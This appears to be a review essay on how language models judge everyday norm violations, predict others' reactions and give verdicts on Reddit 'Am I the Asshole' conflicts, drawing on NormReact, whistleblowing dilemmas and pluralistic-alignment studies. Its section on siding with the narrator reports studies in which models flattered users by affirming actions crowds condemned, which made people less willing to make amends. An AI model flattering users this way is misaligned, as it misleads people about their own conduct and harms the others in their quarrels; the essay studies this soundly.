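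Participants would need to answer separate questions about whether the passenger broke the custom, how appropriate his behaviour was, and how much he was to blame. A single question about whether he did something wrong could cause the same confusion found in the faux pas test. Each person should see only one version, and a model should get each version in a new chat, because seeing more than one would reveal the study's purpose. Both Iranians and outsiders should take part, because Iranians may be more or less forgiving of a foreigner than outsiders are.

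The researchers would compare how much blame drops when the passenger doesn't know the custom. If people's ratings vary about as much as in the American study, with a standard deviation of 2 on a ten-point scale, testing 100 people per version would measure this drop to within about half a point. The researchers would also need to repeat the test with several customs, because a traveller probably gets less leniency for breaking a rule that every guidebook mentions.

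## What models expect to happen after a violation

When an employee says "Morning, Barkley" to a president who expects a title, the people who hear it have to decide whether to react. A metanorm is a shared expectation about who should react to a norm violation, and how. Barkley's deputy could correct the employee privately, but a visiting client who scolded the employee would probably seem ruder than the employee. A model can therefore correctly judge that the greeting was wrong but mispredict how people will react.

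In American scenarios, models expect more gossip and confrontation than people do. Whether they also judge the acts themselves more harshly depends on the model and the kind of act.

### How people react

People often think it best to do nothing about a minor violation. In *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2021) asked 22,863 people to rate responses to acts such as listening to music on headphones at a funeral. Doing nothing got the highest average rating in 31 countries, and an angry remark did in the other 26. People found sanctions more acceptable when the act was worse. People in richer countries were more accepting of gossip and less accepting of physical confrontation, so a model that applied American norms for responding to violations everywhere would make mistakes.

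How people respond to a violation depends on their relationship with the offender. In *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life* (Molho, Tybur and colleagues, 2020), 257 Dutch adults reported over two weeks on violations they had encountered and how they responded. They gossiped in 44% of cases, confronted the offender in 35% and avoided the offender in 35%, sometimes doing more than one. They were more likely to confront an offender they valued, and much more likely to confront one when they were the victims themselves. Those with less power than the offender confronted less and gossiped more. An employee offended by the president's joke is therefore more likely to complain to a colleague than to the president.

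### 450 violations seen by friends, colleagues and strangers

NormReact, the dataset that Rai and colleagues built from Social Chemistry scenarios, tests whether models know who reacts to a violation. Each of its 450 scenarios has a version with a man and one with a woman. In one pair, James wears his brother's and his friend's underwear, and Patricia wears her sister's and her friend's. The observers belong to one of three groups:

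- strong ties: family members and close friends
- weak ties: coworkers, acquaintances and distant friends
- strangers.

Raters and models judged how strongly the violator and the observers would feel eight emotions. Shame, guilt and embarrassment are mainly about one's own conduct, anger, contempt and disgust are mainly about someone else's, and the other two are pride and compassion. For each kind of observer, they also chose which of eight reactions the observer would have (a descriptive metanorm) and which the observer should have (an injunctive metanorm). The reactions were doing nothing, gossiping, confronting the violator verbally, confronting them physically, informing an authority, staying away, praising and celebrating.

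The 871 human raters expected closer observers to be more direct.

| Observer | Do nothing | Confront, verbally or physically |
|---|---|---|
| Strong tie | 22% | 35% |
| Weak tie | 38% | 12.5% |
| Stranger | 60% | 8% |

The raters expected people to gossip but didn't think they should. The violator's gender made no reliable difference.

Closeness also changed the emotions raters expected. Anger, contempt and disgust made up 47% of the emotions they attributed to strong ties and 65% of those they attributed to strangers. Shame, guilt and embarrassment made up 39% for strong ties and about 20% for strangers. A brother may be embarrassed by what James did, or feel guilty for not stopping him, while a stranger has little reason to feel either.

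### Too much gossip and too little shame

Rai and colleagues tested three closed models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) and three open ones (GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 12B). They chose open models small enough to run on their own hardware, so differences between the two groups may come from size rather than openness.

All six models leaned towards action, choosing gossip and verbal confrontation more often than people did, although the closed models and GPT-OSS moved towards doing nothing when the observer was a stranger. The largest excess was in gossip among weak ties, which the open models overpredicted by up to 66%, apparently in percentage points. When asked what observers should do rather than what they would do, the models moved from gossip to verbal confrontation, while people preferred restraint in both cases.

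The two groups of models made different mistakes about emotions.

| | People | Closed models | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violator's shame | 19% | 13–17% | 24–28% |
| Violator's guilt | 22% | 19–27% | 28–32% |
| Strong ties' own shame and guilt, combined | 19% | 4–11% | 4–11% |
| Strangers' own shame and guilt, combined | 9% | close to 0 | close to 0 |
| Largest excess in observers' hostile emotions | – | contempt, up to 18% | anger, up to 27%; disgust, up to 16% |

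The closed models were fairly accurate about the violator, but both groups of models predicted almost no shame or guilt among observers. Rai and colleagues point out that these feelings lead relatives to mediate, compensate the victim or confront the violator in private. A model that leaves them out would predict that James's family will only condemn him, when they might also try to put things right.

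Some of the excess may arise because the models' answers vary less than people's. If people divide between confronting and doing nothing, a model that gives the most likely answer every time will exaggerate whichever reaction is most common. This could explain why models predict too much confrontation by strong ties, but it can't easily explain the excess gossip among weak ties. If the open models' excess reached 66 percentage points, people can have chosen gossip at most 34% of the time. That is less than the 38% for doing nothing, so gossip wasn't people's most common answer.

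The models also linked emotions to sanctions too tightly. People thought a sanction gradually became more likely as an observer's emotion grew stronger. Several models treated a sanction as nearly certain even when the emotion was moderate, especially among weak ties and strangers. The link itself is real, since *Anger and disgust shape judgments of social sanctions across cultures* (Andersson, Vartanova and colleagues, 2024) also connects these emotions with the sanctions people find appropriate. But people often let a remark go even when it annoys them, and they do so more often than the models expected.

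Rai and colleagues suggest three explanations that they did not test. Training text may contain more outrage than everyday restraint, since few people write about the times they said nothing. Training may also reward decisive answers, and safety policies may push models towards open condemnation.

### Three raters per scenario

NormReact guarantees only three raters per scenario. The 871 raters judged three scenarios each, so each scenario received about six ratings, or three for each of the male and female versions. Agreement among raters was moderate, and lower for emotions than for reactions. The overall percentages should still be accurate to within two or three points because they rest on about 2,600 ratings. Claims about a particular scenario are much less reliable, since one more rater could change the majority.

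The raters also reported expectations, which may be wrong. People tend to overestimate how strictly others enforce norms, so inaction may be even more common than the raters thought, and the models' estimates even further off. Gossip was common in the Dutch diaries, but they don't settle the question because the participants were often the victims and recorded only violations they had noticed and minded.

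Rai and colleagues tested only one prompt wording and only American norms. They expect the results to hold with other wordings because the models' answers varied systematically with closeness. That is a reasonable guess, but mentioning in the prompt that people often do nothing might change the totals considerably.

### Predicting whether anyone will react

Rai and colleagues also turned the answers into yes-or-no predictions of whether the violator would feel shame, guilt or embarrassment, whether an observer would feel anger, contempt or disgust, and whether an observer would impose a sanction. They scored the models against the majority of raters and, for comparison, each rater against the majority of the others. The raters' precision and recall were about equal.

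For strangers, Claude had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.73, while Llama had 0.69 and 0.96. These figures appear to concern emotions, because the models scored much lower on strangers' sanctions. Claude missed about a quarter of the cases in which people expected a hostile emotion. Llama missed almost none, but nearly a third of its predictions of such an emotion were wrong. Despite this difference, their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, are close, at about 0.76 for Claude and 0.80 for Llama. Llama's score isn't impressive, because a model that always predicted a hostile emotion would also score 0.80 if people expected one in two thirds of cases.

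Models predicted sanctions less accurately when the observer was more socially distant. The paper reports average F1 scores of 0.8 for strong ties, 0.7 for weak ties and 0.48 for strangers in one passage, but 0.69 for strong ties and 0.56 for weak ties in another, on what seems to be the same task.

But this fall is weak evidence that models understand strangers less well, because F1 tends to be lower when the event is rarer. A rule that always predicts a sanction would score about 0.88 for strong ties, 0.77 for weak ties and 0.57 for strangers, based on how often people expected inaction and assuming they otherwise expected a sanction. This estimate is rough because it counts praise as a sanction and ignores the majority voting. Still, the rule's score falls by as much as the models' average did, and the models don't clearly score higher than the rule.

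The models did worse on what observers should do than on what they would do, with average F1 scores of 0.62 against 0.69 for strong ties and 0.46 against 0.56 for weak ties. Rai and colleagues take this as a sign that models learn what people do more easily than what people think they should do. The same problem with F1 could explain part of the gap if raters chose sanctions less often when asked what observers should do.

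### Reporting a friend or relative

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tests models on crimes where loyalty to the offender conflicts with a duty to report. In each scenario, someone witnesses an assault, fraud or burglary by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a family member. Each crime has four levels of seriousness. The frauds, for example, range from padding a travel expense by $20 to padding a departmental budget by $20,000. The researchers gave 1,296 prompts to six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

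| Question to the model | How often the answer was yes | Effect of closeness |
|---|---|---|
| Is it right to report it? | over 90% | small |
| Do people report it? | about 50% | large |
| Do you report it? | over 90% | small |

The models were asked what was right, what people would do, and what they would decide themselves. In all three cases, they favoured reporting more often when the crime was serious and less often when the offender was close to the witness. But closeness affected their predictions about people much more than their judgments of what was right or their own decisions. For example, when a witness's best friend had broken into a home and taken valuables, o3-mini answered that reporting it was right because friendship shouldn't outweigh the duty to act. But it predicted that people wouldn't report the friend, and cited loyalty.

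These models evidently can predict restraint, which the models in NormReact underestimated. The two results are compatible. Informing on a relative is a familiar dilemma in news and fiction, so the training text probably contains many examples of people who stayed silent, and far fewer of people who heard a rude remark and did nothing. The reactions also differ, since a sister who would never report her brother to the police may still readily shout at him.

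The study has no data on what witnesses do, so it can't show whether the prediction of about 50% is right. Four annotators judged whether 80 of the cases should be reported, and the researchers compared their answers with the models' predictions of what people do. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference was 0.227 according to the text and 0.254 according to a table. If the predictions for these cases also averaged about 50%, the annotators favoured reporting in at most about three quarters of them, compared with over 90% for the models themselves. This only weakly suggests that the models are too strict, because there were so few annotators and an appendix seems to describe a comparison with the models' own decisions instead of their predictions.

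Training strongly affects the gap between what a model considers right and what it expects of people. Four versions of the open model OLMo considered reporting a violation right in 58% to 99% of cases and expected people to report it in 11% to 78%. One version considered reporting right in 58% of cases but expected people to report in 75%.

It is less surprising that the models' own decisions matched their view of what is right. A person who reports a brother may lose the relationship, but a model has no such relationship at stake, so it has no reason to answer "Do you report it?" differently from the question of what is right.

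### Whether models are harsher than people

Models are harsher than people mainly in predicting reactions. The best evidence comes from NormReact, where the same raters and models both judged the acts and predicted the reactions to them. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro rated the acts about as wrong as people did, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated them less wrong, yet all three leaned more than people towards predicting sanctions. Only the open models were harsher than people in both their ratings and their predictions.

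Other studies of how models judge acts have conflicting results. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) gave 21 models 116 short descriptions of violations that Americans had rated in an earlier study. On average, the models were stricter than people about harm, unfairness and restrictions on liberty, and more lenient about disloyalty, disrespect for authority and impurity. Most of them rated mere breaches of custom, such as refusing to replace an old rotary phone, as hardly wrong at all, and more leniently than people did. Calling the president "Barkley" breaches a custom and may show disrespect for authority, so these models would probably judge it more mildly than people would.

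Models may also be more extreme than people rather than stricter. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that two older OpenAI models, compared with 940 people on 60 situations, rated bad acts as worse and good and neutral acts as better. Such models would look strict on a test that contains only violations, such as NormReact or Kirgis's test. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the four models in the 90-society study by Eriksson and colleagues rated behaviour as less acceptable on average than people did, even though many of the acts were as ordinary as talking.

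The results again suggest that models are harsh when they decide on a punishment themselves, though the models tested are old. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which one player divides 30 points with another, and an observer with 10 points can give up some of them to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. GPT-3.5, o3-mini and two DeepSeek models punished more often than people did. People punished more as the split became more unfair, and less as punishing required more points. The models' punishments jumped as soon as the split was 16 to 14, then stayed about as high up to 20 to 10. The number of points required generally affected the models less, perhaps because a model loses nothing real when it gives up points, although the reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, took more account of it. Punishing others also differs from accepting disapproval, which newer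 models often did in the group chats.

*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports some contrary evidence from a study in which models consistently preferred inaction to action in moral dilemmas and tended to answer "no" rather than "yes". The bias towards action in NormReact may therefore depend on its format, in which five of the eight options are sanctions and only one is to do nothing. But a tendency to answer "no" can't explain the whistleblowing results, where the models answered "yes" to reporting more than nine times in ten.

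## Everyday conflicts told by one side, and how far people disagree about them

People who ask a chatbot about a quarrel usually give a long account from their own side. The one-sentence scenes in NormReact don't test how models judge such accounts. Researchers get closer with posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum with over 22 million subscribers. Users describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and commenters reply with a verdict and a reason. They can blame the narrator, the other side, everyone or no one, or ask for more information.

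Posts about everyday conflicts, which averaged 432 words in one collection, give much more context than a scenario such as "argue at a family dinner". The narrator decides what to include, so a model has to allow for a partial account. Dozens of people may answer the same post, and their answers show how divided opinion is.

The voters aren't a cross-section of people, though. They like judging strangers' quarrels online, and Vijjini, Menon and colleagues (2024) warn in *SOCIALGAZE* that they may be disproportionately young, English-speaking North Americans. A model that agrees with them may not agree with Americans in general.

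### Considering each side before judging

Early models could be much harsher than the forum. In one post, a 19-year-old father was vomiting blood and walking to hospital with his two small children when an old man in a wheelchair asked for a push across the street. The father refused. Forum users cleared him, but GPT-3.5 blamed him and called his actions selfish.

Vijjini and colleagues tried to correct such verdicts with SocialGaze, a method that makes a model consider both parties before judging. The model summarises the story, lists the narrator's relevant actions, lists the other people's, and then gives a verdict. They tested it on about 1,500 posts where over 70% of the crowd's verdicts agreed. The crowd had blamed the narrator in 15.9% of these posts, while GPT-3.5 did so in 50.8% without the method and 24.0% with it. GPT-3.5's F1 score, averaged over the two verdicts, rose from 51.8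 to 63.0. Always clearing the narrator would have scored 45.7. Three smaller models gained between one and six points.

Most of GPT-3.5's gain came from blaming fewer people, and it got little better at telling apart the narrators whom the crowd had blamed and those it had cleared. Its average recall for the two verdicts, which doesn't depend on how common each verdict is, hardly moved (64.9 to 65.8). From these figures, we can estimate that GPT-3.5 blamed about 46% of the narrators whom the crowd had cleared, and that SocialGaze cut this to about 19%. But of the narrators whom the crowd had blamed, the share that GPT-3.5 also blamed fell from about three quarters to about half.

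SocialGaze also didn't remove gender bias. Vijjini and colleagues swapped the genders in about 300 stories about conflicts between partners. With SocialGaze, GPT-3.5 blamed male narrators in 27.9% of cases and female narrators in 20.2%, though the stories were otherwise identical. A Llama model showed a larger gap, 38.6% against 28.3%. The crowd saw only the original stories, so the test can't show whether people have the same bias.

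The evidence on age is weaker because nobody experimentally changed the narrators' ages. Models generally agreed with the crowd more often when the narrator was over 30, although the crowd blamed all age groups at similar rates. Older narrators also wrote slightly longer accounts, which may have helped the models match the crowd's judgments.

### Siding with the narrator

More recent studies have found the opposite fault. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, 2,000 posts in which the crowd had blamed the narrator. On average, the models affirmed the narrator's actions in 51% of cases. The Decoder describes one post in which visitors to a park without bins hung their rubbish on a tree. The top human reply said that the lack of bins meant visitors should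 take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

Part of the contrast with GPT-3.5 comes from the choice of posts. Most of a model's mistakes will be harsh if the crowd has cleared most of the narrators, and all of them will be lenient if the crowd has blamed every narrator. The choice of posts can't easily explain the whole difference, since GPT-3.5 cleared only about a quarter of the narrators whom the crowd blamed. The prompts also differed. Vijjini and colleagues asked for a verdict on "the narrator", while Cheng and colleagues studied replies to a user asking for advice.

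The human baseline for these posts is 0% because the researchers selected only posts that the crowd had condemned. Individual commenters often dissent, so a randomly chosen person would have cleared some of these narrators. Cheng and colleagues report that their result held when they used crowdworkers' judgments as the baseline instead. They also tested 3,027 general requests for advice, where the human baseline doesn't depend on such a selection. People endorsed the asker's action in 39% of cases, and the models' average was 48% higher, apparently in percentage points. The researchers say in the paper's 2025 preprint that the human answers probably reflect American norms and aren't meant as an ideal for models.

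Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, used a test that depends less on crowd judgments. They gave each model two versions of 1,000 quarrels, one told by each side, and counted how often it judged both narrators not at fault. They ran the test through the companies' APIs, which most researchers use, and, in May 2026, through the public chat websites.

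| Model | Both sides cleared, programming interface | Both sides cleared, chat website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

For three of the four models, studies that use the programming interface would understate what ordinary users see. For DeepSeek, they would overstate it, and the reason can't be determined from the study.

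Clearing both sides can be consistent. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that his mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and in the other version the mother asks whether she was wrong to go. Someone could reasonably blame neither. The forum has a verdict for this, but the models had to choose between blaming and clearing the narrator. The crowd also judged only one version, so there is no human figure for comparison.

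Measures of gentler ways of siding with a user, such as validating their feelings, are less reliable. In a sample of 100 replies from Klem and Peters's study, GPT-4o labelled 53% as accepting the user's framing of events, while two human annotators labelled 31% and 36% that way. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, found that such measures also count tact as sycophancy. They had a model rewrite human comments that blamed the narrator so that they acknowledged the narrator's point of view. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the rewritten comments scored as much more sycophantic. The table above avoids this problem because it counts only verdicts.

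Being wrongly told they were in the right can affect what people do next. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a model. Those whose model took their side rated themselves about 25% more in the right than those whose model didn't, and were about 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated the replies better and trusted the model more.

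### Lenient with the user, harsh about third parties

This leniency seems to contradict NormReact, in which models expected more gossip and confrontation than people did. But the two tests differ in whose behaviour the model judges, how much information it gets in that person's defence, and what kind of answer it must give.

Users prefer replies that take their side, so training on users' ratings would tend to reward such replies. Nobody rates an answer on behalf of James, the man in NormReact who wears his brother's underwear. James also gives no explanation, while a narrator on Reddit has several hundred words to justify their actions. Finally, telling a user he did nothing wrong is consistent with predicting that his family will be furious.

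*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that models' verdicts depend on how a story is told. With the original posts, models' verdicts were close to the commenters' when over 90% of commenters supported the narrator, but not when over 90% condemned him. The KL divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are, was 0.12 when commenters supported the narrator and above 0.35 when they condemned him. When GPT-4o-mini retold the stories neutrally, without the forum's framing, the figures were 0.12 and 0.14, so the models' favouritism towards the narrator had almost disappeared.

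A check with 100 readers found that the retelling kept the main facts. It may still have dropped excuses that had influenced the models' judgments, so it doesn't show whether models favour the user or just accept his account. A researcher could separate these explanations by keeping a story's wording fixed and varying only whether the user says it is his own or a stranger's. Asking about both blame and likely reactions would also show whether a model that clears the user still predicts that others will confront him.

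An employee who asks whether he was wrong to say "Morning, Barkley" may be told that the greeting was friendly, while Barkley may be told that it was disrespectful if he asks about it.

### Verdicts when people are divided

SocialGaze used only posts on which people largely agreed. Russo and colleagues also included posts that divided people, and used the neutral retellings to limit favouritism and the chance that models would remember the original threads. Their 1,618 dilemmas had 51,776 human verdicts, about 32 each. They asked each model about a dilemma as many times as people had judged it, then compared the shares of "acceptable" verdicts. For example, if 60% of human verdicts and 90% of a model's answers were "acceptable", the difference was 0.30.

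Nine of the ten models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, and the other, o3-mini, is from early 2025. The models' judgments were close to people's when over 90% of commenters agreed, but matched less well as agreement fell. On the most divided dilemmas, the OpenAI models differed from people by about 0.34. If people were split evenly, that would mean the models' answers typically split 84 to 16. According to the paper's 2025 preprint, the models' most common answer in such cases was usually "acceptable".

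The overall averages are less informative. OpenAI's models had an average difference of about 0.25, Claude models about 0.28, and a council that mixed answers from all the models 0.22. The dilemmas were spread almost evenly from complete agreement to an even split, so a model that always gave the majority's verdict would average about 0.25, and so would one that tossed a coin. The pattern is close to what a model would produce if it usually repeated a single verdict. It clearly doesn't match coin tossing, which would do best on divided dilemmas and worst on clear ones.

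Telling the models to answer as Reddit users of various ages and genders didn't help. Borah and colleagues had a similar result with personas in PACT, where the variation in the best model's answers correlated at only 0.24 with human disagreement.

### The values behind the verdicts

People can disagree because they prioritize different values. In an example from Russo and colleagues, someone with two children could afford to pay for a brother's graduate school but doesn't want to. One reply says that the children come first, while another says that family comes first and that this happens once in a lifetime.

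The researchers used a language model to extract values from the reasons that people and models gave, then sorted these values into 60 groups. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for both. But the top ten made up 81.6% of models' mentions and only 35.2% of people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Models gave less attention than people to inclusivity, convenience and communication.

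This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because thousands of people wrote the human reasons, and one person explaining 1,618 verdicts would probably repeat a few favourite values too. The models' narrow range resembles the under-dispersion in NormReact.

A model may also be able to identify a value that it leaves out of an answer. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, asked models to list what a good analysis of a dilemma should consider, and compared the lists with ones philosophers had written for the same dilemmas. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points, while their ordinary answers had covered 68% to 72%. A very small Llama model also covered 81%, which suggests that many of the points were generic or that the judging model scored leniently. Still, models seem able to identify more considerations than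 they mention in their answers.

Russo and colleagues got more varied answers by telling the model which values to judge by. For each answer, they drew a set of values at random, weighted by how often people cited them on that topic. The average difference fell from 0.22 to 0.08, and on the most divided dilemmas from 0.31 to 0.05. Any added variation will help where people are evenly split, but random variation would have made the clear cases worse. On 300 new dilemmas, the average difference fell less, from 0.24 to 0.11.

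### How a model can match every majority and misrepresent opinion

Suppose people split 60 to 40 in the narrator's favour on each of 100 quarrels. One model always sides with the narrator. Another chooses at random, siding with the narrator 60% of the time and blaming him the other 40%.

| | Always clears | Clears 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that match the majority | 100% | 60% |
| Answers that match a randomly chosen person | 60% | 52% |
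| Distance from people's split | 40 points | 0 points |

Suppose that in each of 100 quarrels, 60% of people clear the narrator and 40% blame him. A model that always clears him matches the majority every time, so it gets a perfect score on the usual test, but a user who relied on it would think that all 100 quarrels were clear-cut. A model that clears him in 60% of its answers and blames him in the rest reproduces the split exactly, but it scores much lower, and a user who asks it only once still won't see the split. To inform that user, a model has to include in its answer that about 40% of people would blame him.

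The majority verdict is also an unreliable standard in such cases. If opinion on the forum is really split 60 to 40, a sample of 32 people will produce a majority for the other side about one time in ten. Some of the errors counted in a test against majority verdicts may therefore be due to sampling.

### Majority, split or own view

Reporting the majority view is useful because users often want to know how others will react. An employee choosing how to greet the company's president needs to know what most people at the firm expect, regardless of the model's own verdict on titles. A majority verdict is also short and easy to act on. But it only describes a particular group, and a model that reports the forum's view as everyone's would mislead an employee in Lagos or Seoul.

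When people disagree, reporting the split is more accurate and warns the user that the other party may have a reasonable case. It needn't make the answer worse. Russo and colleagues combined several sets of values into a single answer, which 100 people rated as reflecting more perspectives than an ordinary answer and being about as clear and useful. They preferred it only slightly, in 51.6% of comparisons. The main problem is that models estimate splits poorly, so a figure such as "60 to 40" could be falsely precise, and "people disagree about this" would often be safer. A user who wants to be in the right can also treat any split as permission.

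A model's own view is useful because crowds can be prejudiced or badly informed, and a user who asks "Was I wrong?" may want advice rather than a poll. The model can give that view tactfully. In the study by Isley and colleagues, 200 people compared replies that all told the narrator he was wrong. On a seven-point scale, they rated tactful versions of human comments 1.5 points higher than the originals, and tactful versions of models' replies 0.13 points higher. Only telling models to be more receptive could make them defer to the user, but they stayed independent when they settled on their own judgment first.

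The objection to this option is that one model's view reaches far more people than any commenter's, and many will take it as neutral. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants often described models that had merely agreed with them as objective or fair. A model that finds whoever tells the story not at fault also has no consistent view.

For most quarrels, the model should probably give its own judgment and say plainly whether people would disagree and why. When the user asks how a particular group will react, the model should give that group's likely opinion first. In both cases, it should judge the quarrel as it would if the other party had told the story, and ask for the other side's account if the user leaves it out.
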